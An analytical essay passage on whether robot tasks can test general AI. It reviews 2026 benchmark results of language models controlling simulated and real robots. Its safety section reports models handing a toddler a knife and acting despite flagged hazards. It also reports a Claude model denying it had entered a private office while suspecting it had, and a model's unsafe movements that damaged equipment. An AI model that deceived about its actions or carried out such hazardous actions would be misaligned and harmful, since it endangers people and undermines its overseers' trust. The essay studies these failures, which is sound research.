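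This reply doesn't cover every failure, though. People with dyspraxia move clumsily although their muscles are healthy, and the condition doesn't lower their intelligence. They may chip a plate, but they know that the dirty side should face the water. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. This newer Google DeepMind framework, which has Legg among its contributors, lists motor control as one ability within "generation", its term for producing outputs of any kind, and separates carrying out an action from working out which action to attempt. A robot that drops a bowl has failed at execution, whereas one that places the bowl so that it fills with dirty water has probably failed at planning. Only the planning failure would clearly count against the desk system under Legg's definition.

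Bad execution can still count against a system under Burnell and colleagues' approach, because they regard a system that lags behind people in any of their ten faculties as less general than a human. But the generation faculty also includes writing, speaking and operating a computer, and they leave open how to combine the scores for these skills. With a simple average, the desk system could beat most people at generation while being very bad at handling plates.

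Animals are the opposite case to Hawking. Squirrels jump through trees with a precision that roboticists would like to match, and Goldfeder and colleagues mention echolocation as a skill in which animals far exceed humans, but neither squirrels nor bats have anything like the breadth of human ability. Psychologists call it a double dissociation when some individuals have one ability without another and others have the second without the first. The two abilities then probably depend on partly separate mechanisms.

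People who favour robot tests can answer that they never considered graceful movement sufficient. Animals are a good argument against treating a backflip as a sign of general ability, but a squirrel would fail the coffee test because it couldn't explain at the front door what it wants. This answer is correct, but it weakens the case for the test. The coffee test is beyond a squirrel mostly because it requires language and planning, which the desk system already has. The abilities the desk system lacks are closer to the squirrel's skill at movement.

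The dissociation between movement and abstract thought may also not apply to machines. In animals, the two have different evolutionary histories. But a single AI model can both write contracts and direct a gripper, so getting better at one might make it better at the other. Researchers can find out only by measuring both abilities in the same models.

The desk system can also get the dishwasher loaded by telling someone else how to do it. *Embodiment is indispensable for AGI* asks whether an AI that manages chefs, while people do the cooking, is AGI. Architects don't lay bricks, and nobody doubts their intelligence for that. Morris and colleagues count knowing when to ask a human for help among the abilities that a general system needs.

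A human helper contributes judgment as well as physical work. Someone who hears "put the glasses on the top rack" will turn them upside down, keep them from touching and set aside the cracked one without being told to. The loaded dishwasher therefore reflects the helper's intelligence as well as the AI's. Burnell and colleagues describe the same problem with software tools, which can make a system look more intelligent than it is, as a calculator can for a person. They recommend giving the human comparison group the same tools. By that rule, if the AI may have a helper, the people it is compared with must have one too, and the test then measures how well each gives instructions.

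A fairer helper would do exactly what the instructions specified and nothing else, as a robot arm without any policy of its own would. *Embodiment is indispensable for AGI* describes the best case for an AI without a body as a model that has learned only from images and text, yet can operate any robot at least as well as a person controlling it remotely. Such a model would not need a body to become intelligent, but the obvious way to prove its skill would still be to connect it to a robot.

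These cases make it hard to defend physical ability as a condition of general intelligence in the ordinary sense. But physical ability matters for economic questions, because a restaurant that needs its plates washed gains little from an intelligent system that can't wash them. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore use a separate term, Replacement AI, for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, would rather drop the contested term "AGI" and name the ability that matters. AI that automated AI research could speed up progress enormously without handling objects, whereas AI that made human labour obsolete would need to be good at physical work.

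### Non-physical tests that remain

Robots can't be the only test left until models have saturated the software tests, which they hadn't done as of September 2026. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) collected results for GPT-6 Astra, which saturated FrontierMath Tier 4 but scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (jobs done through a computer's command line), and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam (about 2,500 questions from many academic subjects).

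A better model could score higher, but these scores don't show that people would. Most adults could answer few of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, so Astra's 57.2% hardly counts against it under Legg's definition, which covers only what people can typically do. Morris and colleagues set a higher standard. Their "Competent AGI" has to match at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Even under that standard, a percentage means little until somebody has measured how skilled adults do on the same tasks.

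To supply the missing comparison, Burnell and colleagues propose giving the same tasks, under the same conditions, to the AI system and a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The system's score would be the share of those adults it outperforms.

Tests of some abilities can't have been used up, because hardly any exist. Burnell and colleagues find useful benchmarks for problem solving, perception and knowledge of the world, but large gaps for attention, learning, social understanding and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking). In early 2026, Todd judged that AI systems were worse than almost all people at managing a vending machine while someone was trying to scam them, which is one example of a social weakness.

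Learning over a long period would be a good test of whether a system can do what ordinary people can. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a total of 57% in 2025 but 0% for storing new long-term memories, because the model stayed the same however long anyone worked with it. Hassabis said in January 2026 that nobody had solved this problem. Legg explains why such learning matters using the example of a new employee, who doesn't need to know everything on the first day but has to learn it over time. An examiner could test this without a robot by giving a system an office job for three months and checking whether it makes fewer mistakes in the third month than in the first.

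Harnesses can hide this weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds in which a system uses a strength to make up for a gap, such as keeping a very long record of recent events because it can't form lasting memories. They think such a record becomes unmanageable when a task takes weeks. The harness used with Astra on ARC-AGI-3 relied on a similar workaround, condensing long histories. This was enough for a short game, but it's unclear whether it would be enough for three months of office work.

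Lists of what AI can't do also become outdated quickly. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, reported that the best models did little better than chance at judging whether a video was physically plausible. They also found that top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when given the puzzles as text, which suggests that the models had more trouble seeing than reasoning. Before Astra's release, Todd wrote that models often failed at simple web navigation and couldn't finish a Pokémon game that children can finish. Some of these gaps had surely narrowed by December 2026. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps they listed, and thought only long-term learning needed a breakthrough.

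### "A remaining test" and "the remaining test"

Toby Walsh thinks AGI will probably never have a single test, which fits this mixed record. He told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures only a specific part of intelligence, namely how well a system reasons about new problems and how efficiently it adapts. Testing a robot with a dishwasher also measures only a specific part of intelligence.

Legg proposes a procedure in place of a single test. Examiners first give the system thousands of cognitive tasks for which typical human performance is known, and one failure disqualifies it. If it passes them all, a team gets a month or two to find a cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't. The team may examine the system's inner workings. Legg would call the system AGI, for practical purposes, only if the team found no such task. When the interviewer asked about tests such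 as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, Legg objected to fixed sets of tasks in general, because a developer might build a system that does everything on the list and still fails at something basic.

Robot work is one remaining test of general ability. Tasks that people find easy are still mostly hard for robots, and some of the failures come from poor planning or understanding that a written exam might miss. But calling it the only remaining test implies that some AI system has passed all the others, and that success with a robot would complete the proof. Astra, for one, had not passed all the others in September 2026. And a robot that could make coffee in any kitchen, but was no better at its work after three months than on the first day, would still lack the ability to learn from experience, which almost every working adult has.

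## What AI systems could do with robots by the end of 2026

In July 2026 language models could barely control a robot. They improved quickly that autumn, and by December the best of them could direct an arm to pick up and place rigid objects fairly reliably and scored close to the maximum on several simulated benchmarks. They still failed at inserting a plug or loading a dishwasher, and they often took an hour to do what a person does in a minute.

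Most of the evidence comes from simulation, in which a program calculates how the robot and the objects around it would move. An 80% success rate in simulation is a very different achievement from 80% on a real robot, because a simulator can pause while a language model computes its next command, and nothing in it can really break. Results on real robots are rarer and mostly come from far fewer trials.

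### GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo

In September 2026, OpenAI announced Astra and advertised its skill at computer use and 3D modelling. According to Williams, the 3D models made people wonder whether Astra might also be good at robotics, and Simonian's painting of the Golden Gate Bridge followed a week later. Astra's skill at robotics came as a surprise, although its training had included recordings of teleoperated robots, according to Vedder. Two months earlier, in *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had given several language models control of simulated and real robot bodies. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models of that time completed at most 5.5% of trials on a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks.

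Zhang and colleagues tested Astra on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark of 42 tasks for a robot with two arms. Each task has 50 trials, for a total of 2,100. Each turn, Astra received three camera images, the current position of both arms and a text record of everything it had done so far in that trial. It then had to name a new target position for one or both grippers, or give up. Ordinary software worked out the joint movements. Astra had no ready-made commands such as "pick" or "place" and no depth measurements, and it could take at most 100 turns.

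Astra succeeded in only 22.48% of the trials, but this was higher than the score of any of the 40 specialised robot policies on the public leaderboard. The best of those, DM0.5, scored 19.34%. With the same controls as Astra, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.88% of its trials and DeepSeek-Flash, which had a fifth as many trials, in 1.92%. In September 2026, therefore, only one language model had this ability. Astra's three-point lead over DM0.5 is uncertain, because the language models received a written description of each task and its scoring, and nobody had rerun the specialised policies with the same text.

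The averages hide very different profiles. These are the success rates in RoboDojo's five groups of tasks, all simulated:

| Task group | Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Generalisation to varied scenes | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |

Astra did best on tasks where the hard part was working out what to do. For example, it arranged digits into the largest possible number in 60% of trials and solved an equation with objects on the table in 40%, while no specialised policy reached 5% on either task. But it built a tower in only 2% of trials, against 78.7% for the best policy, and never inserted tubes into a rack, which the best policy did in 59.3%. In one recorded trial, Astra knocked over the tower while reaching for the next block. In a task with mahjong tiles, it could pick out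 the right tile but didn't complete the task in any of 50 trials, while the best policy completed it in 90%.

Astra could also correct itself during a trial, which matters more for general ability than any single success rate. The researchers took eight arrangements of a simple pick-up task that it had already solved, then altered its camera images or its movements without telling it what had changed. Astra succeeded all eight times when the images were upside down, six times when they were mirrored left to right, and three times when every movement was shifted by a random distance averaging 10 centimetres. In one of the mirrored trials, it noted from the camera views that the other arm was beside the scissors, and switched arms. Eight trials per condition are too few to rank these disturbances by difficulty, but they show that Astra was not just replaying fixed movements.

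Zhang and colleagues also began testing Astra on real robots, but had to stop because it repeatedly commanded unreasonable or unsafe movements. Some of these damaged equipment, though none injured anyone. The researchers had the impression that Astra understood the tasks more reliably than it carried them out safely. Success rates in a simulator don't reflect this problem, because hitting the table counts as only one failed trial, even though it could end an experiment on a real robot.

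### With preparation and ten times the steps

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes a test of Astra under much more generous conditions, on 12 simulated benchmarks that cover tabletop arms, robot hands, humanoids, housework and navigation. The first concession was to let Astra prepare before the trials. Benchmarks usually come with recordings of successful attempts, which developers use to train their policies. The researchers let Astra study these recordings where they existed and save whatever material it chose. It typically saved instructions, examples of movements, pictures of good grips, small programs, and procedures for checking its work and recovering from mistakes. The researchers gave Astra the same saved material at the start of every trial. The model itself stayed unchanged, and nothing it learned in one trial carried over to the next.

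The second concession was that, on all but one of the benchmarks, the researchers allowed Astra up to ten times the benchmark's limit on steps per trial. The extra steps continued the same attempt, so anything Astra had knocked over stayed knocked over.

Under these conditions Astra reached 81.9% on RoboDojo and 87.3% on DexJoCo, a benchmark for robot hands. It exceeded 95% on SIMPLE, which uses a humanoid, and on the LIBERO family of tabletop tasks, so those benchmarks are close to saturation. Long-distance navigation improved only a little with more steps and remained the weakest area.

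Most of the RoboDojo result comes from persistence. Success roughly tripled when the standard limit was raised tenfold, so at the standard limit it must have been a little over a quarter, not far above the 22.48% that Zhang and colleagues had found without any preparation. The 81.9% therefore isn't comparable with the scores of the specialised policies, which worked within the standard limit. It is still a real achievement, because completing a task after many attempts still counts as completing it, and repeating the same failed movement wouldn't have produced this gain.

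Preparation helped more on four SIMPLE tasks, where it raised success from 70.8% to 90.8% within the standard limit. Zhang and colleagues instead gave Astra a single demonstration from a different arrangement of the same RoboDojo task. Its success fell from 22.9% to 17.9% when the demonstration consisted of images and positions, and to 12.9% when it was in words. The results don't necessarily conflict, because one example mostly conveys what the task is, which Astra usually understood already, and may lead a model to copy positions that don't fit the new scene. A whole set of recordings, studied in advance and turned into programs, supplies workable movements, which Astra lacked.

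The team lists six limits that remained after all this help, including time and cost. Preparation transferred poorly to tasks that the recordings didn't cover. RoboDojo's open-ended tasks come without recordings, and with preparation Astra did worst on this group, although it had been Astra's second-best group in Zhang and colleagues' test without preparation.

Astra also often couldn't tell whether it had succeeded. In one trial it moved four eggs from a basket into a holder and reported that all were in place, but the trial ended as a failure. In another it concluded that a mug was hanging on a peg because the handle overlapped the peg in the camera image, but the mug ended up on the table. When Astra did notice that something was wrong, it often couldn't find the cause. For example, it assembled a four-piece jigsaw, noticed that the trial had not ended, and kept adjusting the pieces until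 it had pulled them apart.

Other mistakes could not be fixed. Astra tipped over a cup, set it upright and went on pouring, but the liquid had already spilled onto the table. In long tasks, it sometimes undid its earlier work. In one, it put away a laptop and hung a pair of headphones on their stand, then went back to straighten one earcup and pulled the headphones off.

Few of these failures come from weak grip or poor motors. A person who wasn't sure whether a mug was on its peg would look from the side or give it a gentle tug. A system that accepts the first image that suggests success shows poor judgement, which is the kind of failure that people who favour robot tests expect to find.

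### Time and money

Astra was slow even on tasks it had nearly mastered. On LIBERO-Long++, it succeeded in more than 97% of simulated trials within the standard limit, but each trial took almost an hour and used about a million tokens, the units of text and images by which AI companies charge. By the team's rule of thumb, that many tokens cost roughly $1. RoboDojo's standard limits allow between 8 and 76 seconds of robot movement, and Astra needed an average of 55 minutes of computation to produce it. With the larger step limit, an average RoboDojo trial took more than three hours.

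The cost of a task depends heavily on the setup. *单任务要花36美元成本，OpenAI这机器人路线能走通吗？* (数码选购课, 2026) summarises an Nvidia study of this called Astranomy. In October 2026, an agent built on Astra completed 74.8% of the tasks in RoboLab-120, a simulated benchmark for handling objects. The best specialised model was 23.8 points behind. Each success used 30.9 million tokens and cost about $36.40. In a simpler setup, which sent Astra each request without any record of earlier ones, the success rate fell to 66.3% and the cost to $1.96 per task. About 95% of the first setup's cost therefore went on the last eight or nine percentage points of success.

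Even $1.96 is a lot for such work, since a warehouse worker who earns $20 an hour and moves one object every ten seconds costs about six cents per object. The Chinese column argues that prices will fall as they did for customer-service chatbots, where companies learned to use small models for simple requests and large ones only for difficult cases. That is plausible for prices, but slowness is harder to fix this way, because a robot may need the large model just when something is slipping from its gripper.

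### Real robots

The team that tested Astra on 12 benchmarks also ran it on eight real robots, including single arms, wheeled robots and a humanoid, and removed both concessions. Astra had no recordings to study, only a human-written description of each robot's commands, joint limits and camera positions, sometimes with advice on where to grip an object. A time limit, normally 60 minutes, replaced the limit on steps. An operator held an emergency stop throughout, and a person judged success by looking at the objects rather than relying on Astra's report.

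Picking up and placing rigid objects worked in 17 of 18 trials, about as well as in simulation. Astra folded cloth in 2 of 4 trials on one of the arms. A wheeled robot that had to navigate and search succeeded in 9 of 23 trials. Inserting a plug failed in all 11 trials, across three robots.

Two successes in four trials are very little evidence, but 11 failures on three machines are hard to attribute to bad luck or one poor gripper. The failures may still be due more to the equipment than to the model, since Astra got no direct signal of how hard its commands made the robot push. A person inserting a plug by video, without feeling any resistance, would also find it difficult. Having a skilled person control the same arms through the same cameras would show how much of the failure is due to Astra.

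What the cameras could see made a clear difference in another task, putting a flower into a vase. A gripper that holds a stem from above blocks its own camera's view of the opening. With one arm, Astra dropped the flower beside the vase. With two, it moved the free arm until that arm's camera showed the opening, and then put the flower in. People who teleoperate a robot usually watch the scene with their own eyes, so their recordings rarely contain such a movement for a policy to imitate. (Zhang and colleagues saw the same behaviour in simulation, but their instructions to Astra had recommended it.)

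Other successes depended more on human help. With one pair of robot hands, Astra failed all three attempts at grasping, then succeeded in three out of three after someone wrote grasping routines for it.

Persistence had greatly raised the RoboDojo score, but it was far less useful on real machines. A collision could trigger a protective stop that ended the trial. The fingers of one robot hand stalled and heated up to 62 °C during repeated attempts at grasping. Another robot tried twice to collect flowers, and both attempts ended when its torso overheated. On the humanoid, a Unitree G1, Astra succeeded in two of three handling trials, but a single trial took more than an hour, about 90% of which was spent on computation.

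Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, reports a more favourable result from Toloka, a company that sells data for training AI. On a real two-armed robot, Astra selected the right object in 90% of trials when it chose movements directly from camera images, compared with 30% for conventional robot software. When Astra could only choose from a menu of ready-made movements using a text description, it succeeded in 25% of trials at an easier version of the task. A trial with camera images cost about $5, and the delays between commands required adjustments to the setup.

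A language model can also write a robot's program in advance. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) describes a test in which developers used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to produce programs for eight tasks on a real two-armed robot. The programs then ran without the model and succeeded in 92.1% of trials. With 30 trials per task, this is the largest real-robot sample in this section. The method avoids the model's delays and running costs, but it also removes the model's judgement during the task, so the robot can respond only to situations the program covers. That may suit a factory owner. Whether the model can write a good program for a new task, and how much help it needs, would be better evidence of general ability than the robot's success on these eight.

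### Housework in simulation

Artificial Analysis tested language models on real robot arms in October 2026 and on a simulated humanoid in November. The humanoid, also a Unitree G1, has 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. In both tests, the models worked through harnesses like those programmers use to have AI write and run code. In the humanoid test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored trials, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

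Astra's 61 successes were very unevenly spread across tasks, with 40 coming from just four. It succeeded in every trial of playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart that arrives on a conveyor, and navigation, which every other model also completed every time. The dishwasher task only requires moving one dish from a table to the rack, but all the models together managed this in five of 90 trials. In the laundry task, the robot has to move a few pieces of clothing from a chair into a washing machine, and no trial by any model ended with any clothing in the drum.

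A robot can play a melody but can't put away a plate because the piano task is easier. Piano keys stay where they are, and a trial counts as a success if the last key presses match the melody, so a wrong note only wastes time. A plate has to stay in the hand on the way from the table and then fit into a narrow slot, and clothes change shape whenever the robot touches them. Both chores are the kind of trivial task on which Toby Walsh expected Astra to lose to an eight-year-old, although the models had to work with clumsier hands than a child's.

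Artificial Analysis scored the outcome of each trial, not how gracefully the robot reached it. But in cooking, a delay can ruin the outcome. When the 12-benchmark team tried out a household simulation that kept running while Astra computed, Astra correctly decided to turn off the burner once an egg had set, but acted so late that the egg was charred.

### Specialised policies and robots in use

RoboColiseum, a platform that evaluates robot control in simulation, compared four language models with specialised policies in a report of October 20, 2026 (机器之心, *对决RoboColiseum！GPT、Claude、Gemini机器人能力PK，险胜之后还有黑马*, 2026). All four models used the same control software. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 76.28% and GPT-6 Astra 75.99%, practically a tie. According to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, the language models did much better than specialised policies at following instructions and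 understanding space. All four did worse than a specialised policy called Paimon at general manipulation, such as opening doors, pouring and stocking goods.

RoboDojo had produced much the same division a month earlier with different tasks and policies, so it is probably not a quirk of one benchmark. In one RoboColiseum trial, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it so awkwardly that it couldn't lift it. After a hint to hold the pot by its handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. The model could presumably have explained what handles are for, but it didn't use that knowledge to choose its grip until it was given the hint.

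Specialised policies are also much faster. Helix, which the robot maker Figure introduced in 2025, pairs a slow model that interprets the scene with a fast one that updates the robot's movements 200 times a second. In one set of RoboColiseum trials, a language model took nearly two minutes per decision, making about 17 decisions in a 32.5-minute trial. Zhang and colleagues also mention two specialised models from August 2026, Generalist's GEN-1.5 and Skild AI's S1, that learn a new task from a single demonstration. Astra did worse when given this kind of help.

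The two kinds of system can work together. On RoboDojo, the 12-benchmark team combined Astra with π0.5, a VLA model from Physical Intelligence that succeeded in 6.91% of trials by itself. The pair did no better than π0.5 alone when Astra only set the goals and π0.5 carried them out unchecked. When Astra had studied the recordings and also reviewed each proposed movement, the pair succeeded in 54.17% of trials within the normal step limit, but used seven times as many tokens as the best combination without the recordings.

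Language models were improving quickly nonetheless. By late November they held the top two places in Playground's index of robot policies, and nine of the top ten systems were less than three months old. LIBERO went from nearly impossible for language models to nearly solved in about three months, if preparation and extra steps are allowed. Anyone who proposes a robot test for AGI because robots still fail it needs to account for this pace.

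Work outside the laboratory is a harder test. Specialised policies have made the most progress on it, and π0.5 has operated in real homes that were new to it. However, its developers chose tasks to suit the robot's abilities, whereas a household would choose them by what needs doing. After robots beat his "Humanoid Olympic Games" within months, Benjie Holson told Scientific American that he now expects home robots in six years at the earliest, instead of 15. He doubts their safety as much as their skill. A humanoid that starts to fall has to throw a leg forward very fast and hard, which is dangerous for anyone nearby, and one that loses power falls over. Benchmark scores do not measure these dangers, and a more intelligent model would not remove them. Holson would rather put arms and a head on a wheeled base.

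### Reliable, slow and failing

The results divide roughly as follows. "Reliable" here means about nine successes in ten or better under the conditions of the test.

| Task | Result | Simulated or real | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 trials (Astra) | Real | Reliable, but slow |
| Eight fixed tasks with programs written in advance | 221 of 240 trials (Claude Opus 5.5) | Real | Reliable, with no model running |
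| Toy piano, abacus and conveyor | 30 of 30 trials (GPT-6.2 Astra) | Simulated | Reliable |
| Tabletop tasks in LIBERO-Long++ | Over 97% (Astra, with preparation) | Simulated | Reliable, but almost an hour per trial |
| RoboDojo's 42 two-armed tasks | 81.9% (Astra, with preparation and ten times the steps) | Simulated | Slow, over three hours per trial |
| Handling objects in RoboLab-120 | 74.8% (agent built on Astra) | Simulated | Costly, about $36 per success |
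| Folding cloth with one arm | 2 of 4 trials (Astra) | Real | Unreliable, on very few trials |
| Navigating and searching on wheels | 9 of 23 trials (Astra) | Real | Unreliable |
| Putting a dish in a dishwasher | 5 of 90 trials (all models together) | Simulated | Failing |
| Inserting a plug | 0 of 11 trials (Astra) | Real | Failing |
| Loading laundry | No item in the machine in any trial (all models) | Simulated | Failing |

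## What a robot score measures

GPT-6 Astra completed 22% of RoboDojo's trials in one test and 82% in another, and both numbers are correct. The second team had given it recordings to study and up to ten times as many steps. A robot score belongs to a whole system, and the model is only one part of it. For a fixed task with fixed rules,

*S* = *f*(*M*, *H*, *R*)

where *S* is the success rate, *M* the model, *H* the harness and *R* the machine, meaning the robot's arms, grippers, motors and sensors. People who use robots to test general ability want to know about *M*, but a trial only ever yields *S*. To learn about one part, testers have to change it and keep the other two as they were. Even then the answer is only partly general, because the benefit of a better camera, say, may depend on which model uses it.

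### Robot scores and software scores

If a model's coding score could predict its robot score, testing it on robots would be an expensive way to learn what a coding test had already shown. Playground checked whether coding scores predict robot scores using its Robot Intelligence Index, which rates language models and specialised policies on one scale.

The ratings work much like those of chess players. If systems A and B have ratings *R*ₐ and *R*ᵦ, the odds that A outscores B on the same benchmark are

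odds = 10^((*R*ₐ − *R*ᵦ)/400)

A system with a 400-point lead over another has odds of 10 to 1, or a chance of about 91%, of outscoring it on a benchmark. An 800-point lead means odds of 100 to 1. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra had a rating of 2051, and π0, the best policy in the index two years earlier, had about 1250, so the odds were roughly 100 to 1 in Astra's favour. Those odds don't mean Astra could do 100 times as many tasks, because a system outscores one that finishes 10% of a benchmark's tasks whether it finishes 12% or 90%.

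Playground reports that "relative capabilities" rose more than ninefold in three months, after rising 2.4-fold in the previous twelve. Both figures are odds, and they convert to gains of roughly 380 and 150 rating points. The leader therefore gained about two and a half times as much in a quarter of the time, which is still a very sharp acceleration. A count of tasks is more concrete. On the five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, and then to 43% in three months.

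How long this will last is much less certain. The odds doubled about every five months over two years, and about every five weeks from September. But the faster trend covers only twelve weeks, and 281 points of the rise came within eight days, when Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra appeared. Playground extends both trends by a year for the hardest tasks on RoboDojo-RC, a benchmark with real robots. The top language model now finishes one in ten of these tasks, at about 30 minutes and $115 per finished task. On the slow trend it would finish only about a quarter. On the fast trend it would finish nine in ten, at about three minutes and $12 each. All of that saving would come from failing less often, because the current figures include the time and money spent on about nine failures for every success. The two forecasts are so far apart that the index is little help in predicting when such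 tests will become too easy for robots.

The comparison with coding covers 21 language models and 13 coding benchmarks. The rank correlation between coding skill and robot rating is 0.81, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. A high correlation is to be expected, because these models control a robot largely by writing code. For models released before October, coding scores could have predicted robot ratings fairly well.

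The newest leaders broke the pattern by rating well above what their coding scores predict. GPT-6.2 Astra is 382 points above, which multiplies its odds by nine, and Claude Fable 5.2 is 190 points above, which triples them. GPT-6.2 Astra's average percentile in coding was only seven points higher than its predecessor's (86 against 79), but its robot rating was 317 points higher. Between two versions of Google's Gemini 4, coding rose much more, from 64 to 84, but the robot rating rose by only 70 points. The two leaders' surplus barely shrinks when the prediction also includes a general intelligence index. So the robot scores contain information that the software scores lack.

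The surplus may not reflect general ability, though. Playground believes that AI companies have begun training their models specifically for robots, but concedes that public results can't establish the cause. If it is right, the surplus shows which company invested in robot training, which matters more to a robot buyer than to someone looking for AGI. But the new models may also be better at reasoning about space and movement in general, which coding tests hardly measure. Testers could try to distinguish between these explanations by giving the models an unusual robot body, with controls that no company had trained for, and checking whether the lead remained.

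### Safe in text, unsafe with a robot

Some safety studies compare text and robots more directly by testing the same model on the same situation in both forms. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models on six everyday scenarios. The models had almost no trouble with the scenarios as written hypotheticals. But when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations, and Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so these rates don't predict how often such failures would happen in a home.

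They attribute much of the problem to models that fail to understand their surroundings. A model that doesn't recognise the object in its gripper as a knife has failed to perceive it correctly, but its intentions may be fine. The denials are harder to excuse, because a model that suspects it has been in the office understands enough to say so. A count of unsafe outcomes doesn't separate these two kinds of failure.

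*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) recorded whether a model mentioned the danger before it acted. Its eleven laboratory and household tasks pair a harmless-sounding instruction with a hazard in the scene. In one, the robot is told to put away whatever needs to stay cold, but one of the items is a *Salmonella* culture and the fridge is for chemicals. Each task comes in six settings, from a chat question about an imaginary robot to control of a simulated arm, and the clue to the hazard is available in all of them. Averaged over six models, the rate of unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% with the simulated arm. In 73% of the unsafe trials, the model had flagged the hazard and went ahead anyway, sometimes after the operator had insisted. In another task, the only free place to put a knife is a child's toy box. Models put it there in 4 of 240 trials when they gave a single answer, and in 69 of 120 when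 they acted step by step.

The whole increase in the averages came from the three open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%. The three closed models showed no measurable change. One of them, Claude Fable 5.2, is the successor to a model that did badly in Anthropic's study, and its rate stayed between 11% and 31% in every setting. The closed models' results limit how far the Anthropic result generalises, but they don't clear closed models as a group. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) tested seven closed models in text and in simulation, and six of them on a real two-armed robot, and reports that their refusals of harmful requests did not carry over to robot control. Handling an order to do harm is a different test from handling a hazard that nobody has mentioned, and a model may do better on one than the other. In *SafetyALFRED*,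 Torres-Fonseca found a related gap in eleven models from the Qwen, Gemma and Gemini families, which recognised kitchen hazards in questions better than they dealt with them when acting.

For the argument about AGI, this is probably the best evidence that written tests miss something. A person who knows that knives don't belong in toy boxes usually acts on that knowledge. But much of the gap may have little to do with having a body. In Alt's settings, the unsafe rate went up by 11 percentage points when an image replaced the written description, by 8 when the model had to answer with robot commands, by 7 when it acted step by step, and by 9 when its commands moved the simulated arm. Only the first increase is statistically distinguishable from zero. An AI system that books flights through a web browser also looks at images, issues commands and acts step by step. Some of the same failures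 might therefore show up in a good test of computer use.

### What the harness contributes

In *JustRUA*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) suspected that much of Astra's reported weakness at precise work on RoboDojo came from the official harness. To test this, they kept the model and the simulated robot fixed, changed one part of the harness at a time, and ran Astra on 111 trials covering all 42 tasks. The table lists the changes they kept, each added to the ones above it. Scores run from 0 to 100 and include partial credit, and the costs are minimum estimates.

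| Harness | Score | Full successes | Cost per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official harness | 29.7 | 22.5% | Not reported |
| Keeps every image from the trial | 34.7 | 27.1% | $3.76 |
| Stops each movement after about 0.8 seconds | 38.0 | 31.0% | $4.94 |
| Reports what the gripper's sensors measure | 39.8 | 33.3% | $5.51 |
| Adds estimated distances to each image | 42.4 | 35.4% | $7.74 |
| Lets the model run code, with no limit on decisions | 50.3 | 43.3% | $12.53 |

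(The success rate in the first row comes from the full 2,100 trials.) The rate nearly doubled although the model was the same throughout.

Some of the official harness's faults would have hampered any controller. The software that plans the arm's path occasionally sent the arm sweeping wildly across the table. The harness completed the whole movement before sending another image, so Astra lost points for an error it hadn't made and couldn't stop. Cutting every movement short let Astra see and correct such errors. With this change and the longer memory, Astra's score on precision tasks came close to that of DM0.5, then the strongest specialised policy on the leaderboard.

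The official harness also reported the gripper opening that Astra had commanded, not the actual opening. In one trial, Astra commanded an opening of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a tube between the fingers stopped them at 0.44. The official harness would have reported only the 0.24, leaving Astra to judge the grip by eye, like a person with numb fingers. In 42 trials that Wang and colleagues reviewed on video, the gripper closed on nothing 47 times without sensor readings or distances, 41 times with the readings and 16 times with both. The distances were wrong by tens of centimetres, but they ranked the objects correctly from near to far, which was apparently enough to reduce the misses.

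Once Astra could run code, it did so almost entirely for geometry, to work out from camera images where an object was in the room. On one layout of the task of inserting tubes into a rack, its score rose from 40 to 100. Astra had never succeeded at this task in the first RoboDojo test. One layout is thin evidence, but it is enough to show that its earlier failures did not reflect a fixed limit of the model.

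More elaborate harnesses weren't always better. Ready-made commands such as "pick" and "hand over" lowered the score from 38.0 to 34.6, and Astra dropped more objects. When Astra had to give each target as an offset from the gripper's current position, the arm hit objects almost three times as often. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* likewise found that Astra did worse when it commanded joint angles than when it commanded gripper positions. A person would also pour tea badly if they had to specify the angle of each elbow and wrist.

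The model deserves less credit for a robot's success if the harness makes some of the decisions, but not if the harness only supplies information. Distances and grip readings replace what people get from their eyes and fingertips, and the model still has to decide what to do with them. A programmer's grasping routine makes some of those decisions, so when a robot succeeds with one, part of the skill is the programmer's.

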